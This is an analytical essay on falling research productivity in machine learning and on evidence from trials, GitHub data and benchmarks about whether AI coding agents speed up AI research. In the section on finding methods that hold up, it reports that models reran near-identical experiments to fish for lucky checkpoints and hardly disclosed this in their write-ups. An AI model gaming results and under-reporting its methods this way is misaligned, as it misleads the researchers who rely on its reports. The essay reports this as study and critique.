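*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. In its best-known example, keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The 2017 version of the study estimated that research productivity fell about 6.8% a year for chips and 5% a year for crop yields. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen further, 41-fold, because growth also slowed somewhat.

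Applying the same definition to machine learning gives a much steeper fall. If algorithmic progress kept a steady pace while the number of AI authors grew 34% a year, research productivity fell by about a quarter every year. This estimate is based only on the number of researchers, so if tools also made each of them faster, ideas became harder to find even more quickly.

But research can still have a good return when its productivity falls steeply, and efficiency in machine learning grows far faster than the economy. To account for this faster growth, economists calculate the return to research, *r* = λ / β, the long-run percentage gain in *A* from 1% more effort. When progress and effort both grow steadily, *r* equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of effort.

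| Field | Measure of effort | Estimate of *r* | Long-run gain from doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | 1.2-fold |
| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests run per day | 0.83 | 1.8-fold |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 2.7-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 3.0-fold |

Erdil and colleagues made all four estimates, and the ranges are 90% intervals. By these estimates, ideas in machine learning get harder to find, but each doubling of effort has still brought a large gain.

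The estimates depend heavily on the measure of effort. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted people who wrote papers about both computer vision and deep learning. Their simple estimate of *r*, 1.45, implies that this group grew about 1.9-fold a year. Hardly anyone combined the two subjects in 2012, so some of the growth must come from vision researchers who switched to neural networks. If effort instead grew 34% a year, as the number of AI authors on arXiv did, *r* would be about 3.1.

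Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for progress in each of the two machine learning fields, the average doubling time, which they used to narrow a very wide starting range of possible returns. The chess estimate rests on 255 measurements. The simple method of dividing the growth rates can be far off, since it gives 2.4 for Stockfish, about three times the more careful estimate.

The US figures are also uncertain, because research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 66 yearly observations gave only about as much information as three for estimating λ and β separately. A test couldn't rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

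Two newer analyses estimate the return for AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which would put the return above 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the return at about 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency, staff at leading AI companies and computing power for experiments each roughly triple every year.

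None of these calculations isolates the effect of tools. Author counts leave out better software and faster chips, so gains from either make additional researchers look more productive than they were.

### Did researchers finish more, or did more people join?

A tool can increase a field's output in two ways. It can help existing researchers finish more projects, or it can reduce the training newcomers need, so that more people join, as outsiders did in motion sensing after the Kinect.

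Three kinds of data help to show whether a tool made researchers faster or added more of them. If it made them faster, papers per author should rise. If it drew new people into the field, the share of first-time authors should rise, and more of them should come from unrelated backgrounds.

Counting papers per author is complicated by larger teams. Suppose two people each write a paper alone one year, and the next year they write the same two papers together. Each now has two papers instead of one, but their combined output has not changed. Li and colleagues therefore divided each paper equally among its authors. From 2010–2012 to 2023–2025, computer science authors on arXiv changed as follows:

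| Yearly average | 2010–2012 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers carrying an author's name | 1.54 | 2.36 |
| Authors per paper | 2.64 | 4.75 |
| Papers per author, after dividing each paper among its authors | 0.58 | 0.50 |

By 2021–2023, the number of authors had risen about tenfold and the number of papers about 8.4-fold. The average researcher was named on 53% more papers but produced about 15% less when each paper's credit is split among its authors. This fall came before AI assistants could have had much effect. If we credit each paper only to its first author, who usually does most of the work in this field, papers per person hardly changed.

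This suggests that most of the growth came from more people. But the average can stay flat while experienced researchers publish more, if many newcomers publish little. Suppose 100 researchers write one paper each, and a tool raises this to 1.5. If 100 newcomers then join and write half a paper each, the average is still one. Li and colleagues found this pattern between 2021 and 2025, when the output of authors who published in both years rose 41% but the overall average hardly changed. They didn't repeat the comparison for the years when frameworks spread, so experienced researchers may have made a similar gain then.

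Papers also differ in how much work they contain. If tools let researchers attempt larger projects, papers per person could stay level while the work in each paper grew. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that the average reference list in a NeurIPS paper grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to 61 in 2022. Longer lists may mean researchers have more prior work to master, or just that they cite more generously.

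Backgrounds give some support to the idea that the field became easier to enter. Li and colleagues compared people who posted their first computer science paper on arXiv in 2010 with those who did so in 2024:

| What the newcomers had published before | Growth in yearly newcomers, 2010–2024 |
|---|---|
| Computer science papers | 6.9-fold |
| Only papers in other fields | 19.9-fold |
| Nothing on record | 20.9-fold |

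In 2024, 26,104 newcomers had published only in other fields. About 40% of them came from the life sciences or medicine and 35% from engineering. We would expect this pattern if frameworks and checkpoints let biologists train networks without years of study. We would also expect it if biologists supplied data and their coauthors did the programming, or if neural networks became more useful in biology. About three-quarters of newcomers to arXiv had also published somewhere before.

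Newcomers still relied on experienced colleagues. Among people who published their first computer science paper between 2010 and 2022, about 91% had a coauthor who had already published in the field. Of these, 71% published again within three years, compared with 52% of people on teams made up only of newcomers. Established groups may choose more promising students, so this gap doesn't prove that supervision helped. But if tools had largely replaced training, we would expect more newcomers to start without an experienced coauthor.

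### When a field gets crowded

Adding researchers may also make a field slower to adopt new ideas. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined about 90 million papers across many subjects. When a field published more papers a year, citations went increasingly to already famous papers, and the list of most-cited papers changed more slowly. They suggested that overloaded readers fall back on well-known work, and that so many new ideas appear at once that few get enough attention to spread.

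If extra researchers added less to progress, λ in the production function would be lower. A tool that lets many more people publish could then increase the number of papers much more than the rate of progress. However, citations measure progress only indirectly, and machine learning is a partial counterexample, because the Transformer replaced the LSTM as the standard design for language models while the field was growing very quickly.

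### When computing power is the scarce input

So far, *m* has covered everything that helps researchers, including computing power. But an experiment needs both a person to design it and a machine to run it.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company increases its compute per researcher by σ percent. When σ is high, researchers can make up for missing compute by designing experiments more carefully. When σ is 0, the two work only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers, so extra researchers without extra compute add nothing.

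Suppose labor and compute matter equally at the start, and a tool multiplies labor while compute stays the same. The standard formula gives these increases in effective research effort:

| σ | Labor doubles | Labor rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 1 | 1.41-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.33-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 0 | No increase | No increase |

The exact value of σ matters little for a tool that doubles researchers' speed, unless σ is close to 0, but it matters far more for a tool that makes them ten times faster. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed σ = 1 when modeling how research would grow as scientists used more compute.

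Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's compute per employee with the price of labor relative to compute, and got opposite answers depending on how they measured compute. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, which means that compute and labor replace each other easily. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

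A hypothetical example shows how the same history can produce both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same, and a company responds by using six times as much compute per researcher. The company seems very willing to replace labor with compute, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of log 6 / log 2, or about 2.6.

Now suppose its largest models also now take six times as much compute to train. Each researcher can run as many full-size experiments as before, but each experiment costs three times as much, because it needs six times the compute at half the price. Experiments per researcher stayed the same although their price tripled, so σ is 0.

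Raw compute is the better measure if results from small models carry over to large ones, but the number of large experiments matters more if researchers need to test ideas near full size. The re-tests give some support to the need for large tests, since an optimizer's advantage shrank and one change to the Transformer failed as models grew.

The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance and pushes the second estimate toward 0. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The assumed ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

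The estimate for raw compute is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as similar, but a value below 1 means compute limits what extra labor can achieve in the long run. They also used total staff numbers because they couldn't separate researchers from other employees. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

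If σ was low in the 2010s, frameworks and GPUs increased each other's value. Faster coding would have produced few extra results without machines to run the experiments, and extra machines would have gone unused without people to program them, so we could not calculate each tool's separate share of the progress.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could measure σ by randomly giving research teams different amounts of labor and compute. Because this would be expensive, they propose, as an alternative, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

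## Comparison: what the earlier tools suggest about AI coding assistance

AI coding assistants give a research group more labor but no more compute, so they shift the balance between the two that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. The first widely used one, GitHub Copilot, appeared in 2022 and suggested the next lines as a programmer typed. Newer ones are agents, in which a language model writes code, runs it, reads the output and tries again with little supervision. Several groups have measured the effects of these tools at different steps between faster tasks and faster research progress. For coding, the results look much like those for earlier tools. Unlike GPUs and frameworks, though, agents have also begun to choose experiments.

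### Speed on single tasks

METR ran a randomized trial of AI assistants, which nobody seems to have done for frameworks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 programmers to list tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each of the 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. The tools of early 2025 are obsolete, so the 19% figure is out of date. The mistaken belief still matters, because many newer speedup figures come from asking people how much faster they are.

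Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for people from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though the true effect could be zero in either group. Both estimates are probably too low, because METR had cut the pay and many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI.

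Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so the whole list takes 74 hours instead of 100. If the programmer keeps those two tasks out of a trial, the trial will measure a saving of 10% when the true saving is 26%.

Estimates based on the work people now do with AI instead overstate the speedup. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing code changes, with each document or change taking an hour. If AI halves the time per code change, the engineer can finish four documents and eight changes a day. That work would take 12 hours by hand, which suggests a speedup of 1.5. But the engineer's old workload of four documents and four changes now takes six hours instead of eight, a speedup of only 1.33. The gain in value lies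 between the two, depending on how useful the extra code changes are. If AI makes code changes five times faster, the range widens to between 1.67 and 3.

Any estimate for frameworks would have the same problem, because nobody would have spent 40 years deriving the 10,000 network designs that Jozefowicz and colleagues tested.

Two estimates from finished work are therefore upper limits. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven METR staff saved time by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they gave to an agent. Epoch AI studied 41 main contributors to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they produced code that would have taken one engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Language models estimated the times, and for a typical piece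 of work the highest of three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

People seem to distinguish speed from value when asked about both. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial.

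### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra code reaches users. The study covers more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and matches each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person in the same week one year earlier. The table shows programmers' output after they adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a pull request asks colleagues to review changes before they join the main program.

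| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human work that AI has not replaced, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one step and human effort at the next, so extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer. If code and human effort matter equally at the start, the formula used earlier for labor and compute implies that even unlimited code would raise the next step's output by only 26%. The measured gains are larger partly because agents also do some of the later work.

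More releases do not necessarily mean more useful software. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no rise in total use during the first three months after launch. A growing share of the new apps had hardly any users.

At one company that set a target for output, the strain moved to reviewers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of this mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

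Some of that rise would have happened anyway or came from other changes at the company. Hao He and coauthors compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and estimated a 1.46-fold effect from AI. Two stricter methods gave initial estimates of only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. These methods probably understate a gain that grows with practice, but developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the true effect is quite uncertain.

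The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the extra work was not just the old work split into smaller pieces. But the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo changes more often, although code that works but is hard to maintain would not show up in that measure.

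The gain also depended on the age of the project. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The programmers in Becker's study worked on mature projects averaging 1.1 million lines, which may be one reason they gained nothing.

Paper counts have the same weakness as pull request counts. Li and colleagues found that established authors' output rose between 2021 and 2025, but the count can't show whether AI caused the rise or whether the extra papers are sound.

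### Choosing experiments

Research throughput depends on which experiments people run as well as how fast they write them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested skill at choosing experiments separately from coding. It gave AI models eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Each attempt could use one NVIDIA H100 GPU for 40 hours. The standard for each task was the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits.

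The main score is the expert's computing time divided by the model's. If the expert needed 20 GPU-hours to reach some result and the model needed 10, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

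Improvement in the quality of the final result has not sped up in the same way. Quality relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period. Recent models therefore reach an expert's result much sooner, but their ability to surpass it has not improved as quickly. A laboratory trying to improve on the best existing method needs better final results more than it needs to match experts sooner.

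The tasks also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the ratio for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the human experts never attempted this harder version. The models also rarely repeated a run with a different random seed, while the best experts measured the variation between seeds at the start and ignored any smaller gain.

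None of 540 submissions from the models contained a component missing from the published literature. This is weak evidence about whether models can invent, since none of the experts' submissions contained one either. About 72% of the experts' entries combined existing methods, and most of the rest tuned a known recipe. Forty GPU-hours may be too short to invent anything.

Judging whole proposals is harder to test, because experts often disagree. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and estimated that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's preferred answers 77% of the time.

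### Finding methods that hold up

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested directly whether AI models could invent a method that matched the gains from a recent human invention they had never seen. That invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and 3,000 GPU-hours each, but no internet access.

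GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed down training, and the figure fell to 15% when scores were compared after equal running time. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This is the best-of-20 problem from the re-tests, but here the models did it deliberately and hardly mentioned it in their write-ups.

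Newer models did better but still fell short of the human paper's results, even though their training data probably included the paper. Fable 5 also fell short when it was given the paper's text. The models therefore had trouble making the idea work even when they had it. The test covers only one invention, so it doesn't show how models would do on an easier one.

Results from the NanoGPT speedrun are similar, on a smaller scale. METR let six models try to improve on the record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on each. Careful rechecking showed that Claude Opus 4.8 had cut training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while the apparent gains from two older models were only noise. METR estimated that a human contributor needs about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labor, for each 1% reduction.

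At that rate, $10,000 of human labor would buy about 4%. But METR counted only labor for the humans, while experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. Without the experiments, the agents would have cost about as much as people. The contest's maintainer thought most of the agents' changes were worth keeping, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would do less for other models.

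Agents have also beaten people on research with a measurable goal. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents develop training methods that make a language model less prone to faults such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and starting the agents off with human ideas did not help. The researchers had at most eight hours, very little time for a research project, and standard benchmarks defined success. We expect agents to do best on this kind of work.

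### The case for treating AI as one more tool

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert bases part of his argument on AutoML, a field that aimed to find network designs and training settings automatically. He recalls the excitement about AutoML during his PhD, from 2017 to 2022, but writes that the hype "never translated into changing my job".

Lambert expects language models to do much more than AutoML did, and he already calls coding assistants superhuman. But he thinks friction will offset much of the gain. Agents can lower a model's loss without making it more useful to people. Thousands of copies of the same model tend to propose similar ideas, and few researchers could think of 300 useful tasks a day for them. Managers still have to decide which projects get scarce compute. He therefore expects progress to be closer to linear than accelerating.

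He also describes better infrastructure as a fixed improvement in how fast a company can experiment. In the idea production function, this is a one-time rise in the tool multiplier, so its effect on the pace of research would fade.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, use much larger precedents, including electricity and the internet, so their comparison allows for enormous effects. *AI is not normal technology* objects that a gradual start does not put AI in the same class as past inventions. That seems right. An ordinary tool and a very unusual one could both spread slowly at first, so whether the precedents apply depends on what the tools do.

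### The case against

Earlier tools each took over one part of a project, so Amdahl's law limited the overall gain. In the example of a 100-day project with 30 days of coding, instant coding made the project 1.43 times as fast. If an assistant also gets through the other 70 days 1.5 times as fast, the project takes 47 days, which is 2.1 times as fast overall. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks in an AI company's research, in six categories, and rates how far AI automates each one. Assessing a framework would not have required such a list, because each framework took over only one part of the work.

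Assistants also keep improving. In the earlier example, a one-time doubling of researchers' effective effort sped up progress only for a while. If the tool's contribution instead doubles every year, efficiency eventually doubles about every five months instead of every nine, for as long as that continues. The earlier tools also arrived as a series, so the difference is one of degree, but users had to learn a new framework to get the next gain, while an assistant can improve overnight with a new model.

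Companies with a great deal of compute get these gains first. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's research organization logs 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labor, whereas in June 2026 agents were still doing less work than people. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) reports that most people he meets at leading laboratories now write code entirely through AI systems, and often have AI write the tests and check the code too. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he knows these laboratories well but has a stake in the claim.

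Anthropic's figures are large but hard to interpret. METR reports that Anthropic's staff estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, and that the company said the model increased merged lines of code eightfold. Anthropic urged caution about the productivity estimate. The GitHub data show that gains in lines of code shrink the most on the way to a finished product.

A more basic difference is that AI research produces the assistants themselves, so a better assistant, unlike a better GPU or framework, can help build its successor. The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, includes this feedback. It allows for the possibility that improving judgment about experiments is enough to make progress feed on itself even after coding is fully automated. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the model, the probability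 of that outcome rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

They call these results naive extrapolations. The main assumption, a big one, is that the ability to choose experiments improves as fast in a company's largest projects as on eight tasks that fit on a single GPU. The steady 14.6-month trend in final results on the same benchmark would support a much less dramatic conclusion.

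### Compared with GPUs

GPUs shortened training runs, while AI coding assistants mostly shorten the work between them. For the researcher with five-day runs and half a day of work between them, a tenfold faster GPU raised runs per month from 5.5 to 30. An assistant that did all the work between runs instantly would raise them only to 6. Where compute is the main constraint, the speedup from GPUs therefore greatly overstates what faster coding can do.

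If an assistant also helps the researcher choose better experiments, and this halves the number of runs needed to test an idea from 12 to 6, the researcher can go from finishing about one test every two months to one a month. Extra hardware would have a similar effect. But many of the 12 runs were needed to separate real gains from luck, so if the assistant saves runs by skipping repeats, the researcher will finish more tests but the results will be less reliable.

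Two habits from the GPU years apply more directly to AI coding assistance. People exaggerated GPU speedups by comparing GPU code with slow CPU code, and now they exaggerate AI speedups by comparing AI-assisted work with hand coding that nobody would have done. Researchers also used faster chips to train larger models, and programmers with AI have been writing larger pull requests.

### Compared with frameworks

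Of the earlier tools, frameworks are the most similar to AI assistants used for coding. Both remove what Brooks called accidental difficulty. Both also make it easy to try many variants, which produces false improvements unless researchers compare the variants carefully. The precedent of frameworks suggests a modest gain for an ordinary project and a larger one for projects that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

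A framework gives the exact gradient of whatever program it receives, so users don't need to check the calculus. But an assistant's code can be wrong in ways nobody expects, and its account of the results can be misleading. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all the models' research carefully. Review could take up much of the time that assistants save, whereas it took up little of the time that frameworks saved.

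Frameworks also left the choice of design to the researcher. Automated search, which Lambert had in mind, is a better precedent for agents that run their own experiments. Its record is mixed, since neither the search by Jozefowicz and colleagues nor the one behind the NAS cell found a layer that reliably beat the LSTM. Those programs could only rearrange parts that researchers had given them. Agents can read the literature and change their approach, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that stronger runs more often combined or modified published methods. The failures of automated search are therefore weak evidence about agents, though the agents in METR's speedrun test also spent much of their effort on tuning.

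### Compared with cloud computing

When the cloud made business ideas cheaper to try, more start-ups got funding and more failed, but the survivors gained more in value. The app marketplaces show a similar rise in new apps and in apps that nobody uses, but total use has not yet grown. It may grow later, since the app data cover three months after each launch, while Ewens and colleagues followed start-ups for years.

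Like cloud computers, assistants cost money each time somebody uses them. At the company that Hao He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests rose about 1.7-fold. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most each use more than $7,000 worth of output a day at the prices outside customers pay. Free notebooks helped people with no GPU, but less wealthy universities still fell behind, and heavy use of agents is much harder for those universities to afford.

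Cloud computing is a weaker precedent for who gets the tool first. Amazon sold the same machines to everyone, including its competitors, and Google released Colab for anyone with an account. An AI company can use a new assistant on its own research before selling access to others, and it already owns the GPUs for the experiments. If assistants speed up research, the effect should appear first inside a few companies, where outsiders can't easily measure it.

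### Compared with model hubs

Checkpoints saved more time than frameworks in the illustrative project because they removed whole stages of work. An agent that could take a research question and return a sound result would do the same, leaving no slow human step to limit the gain. The 15% result from Owen and Bye measures how far two models from 2026 were from doing that on one problem. Epoch AI expects to repeat the test, and the trend will be more informative than the first score.

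Agents also depend on the same shared work. In the speedrun and in TasteVal, they mostly applied methods that other people had published, just as users of a hub build on models that other people have trained. But thousands of people can download the same checkpoint and report its faults, while an agent writes new code for each user, who may be the only person ever to check it.

Model hubs drew researchers toward fine-tuning released models, and AI assistants may similarly draw them toward problems where results can be scored quickly and clearly, because agents do best on these. METR notes that people already shift toward tasks that AI has made easier, including some they would not otherwise think worth doing.
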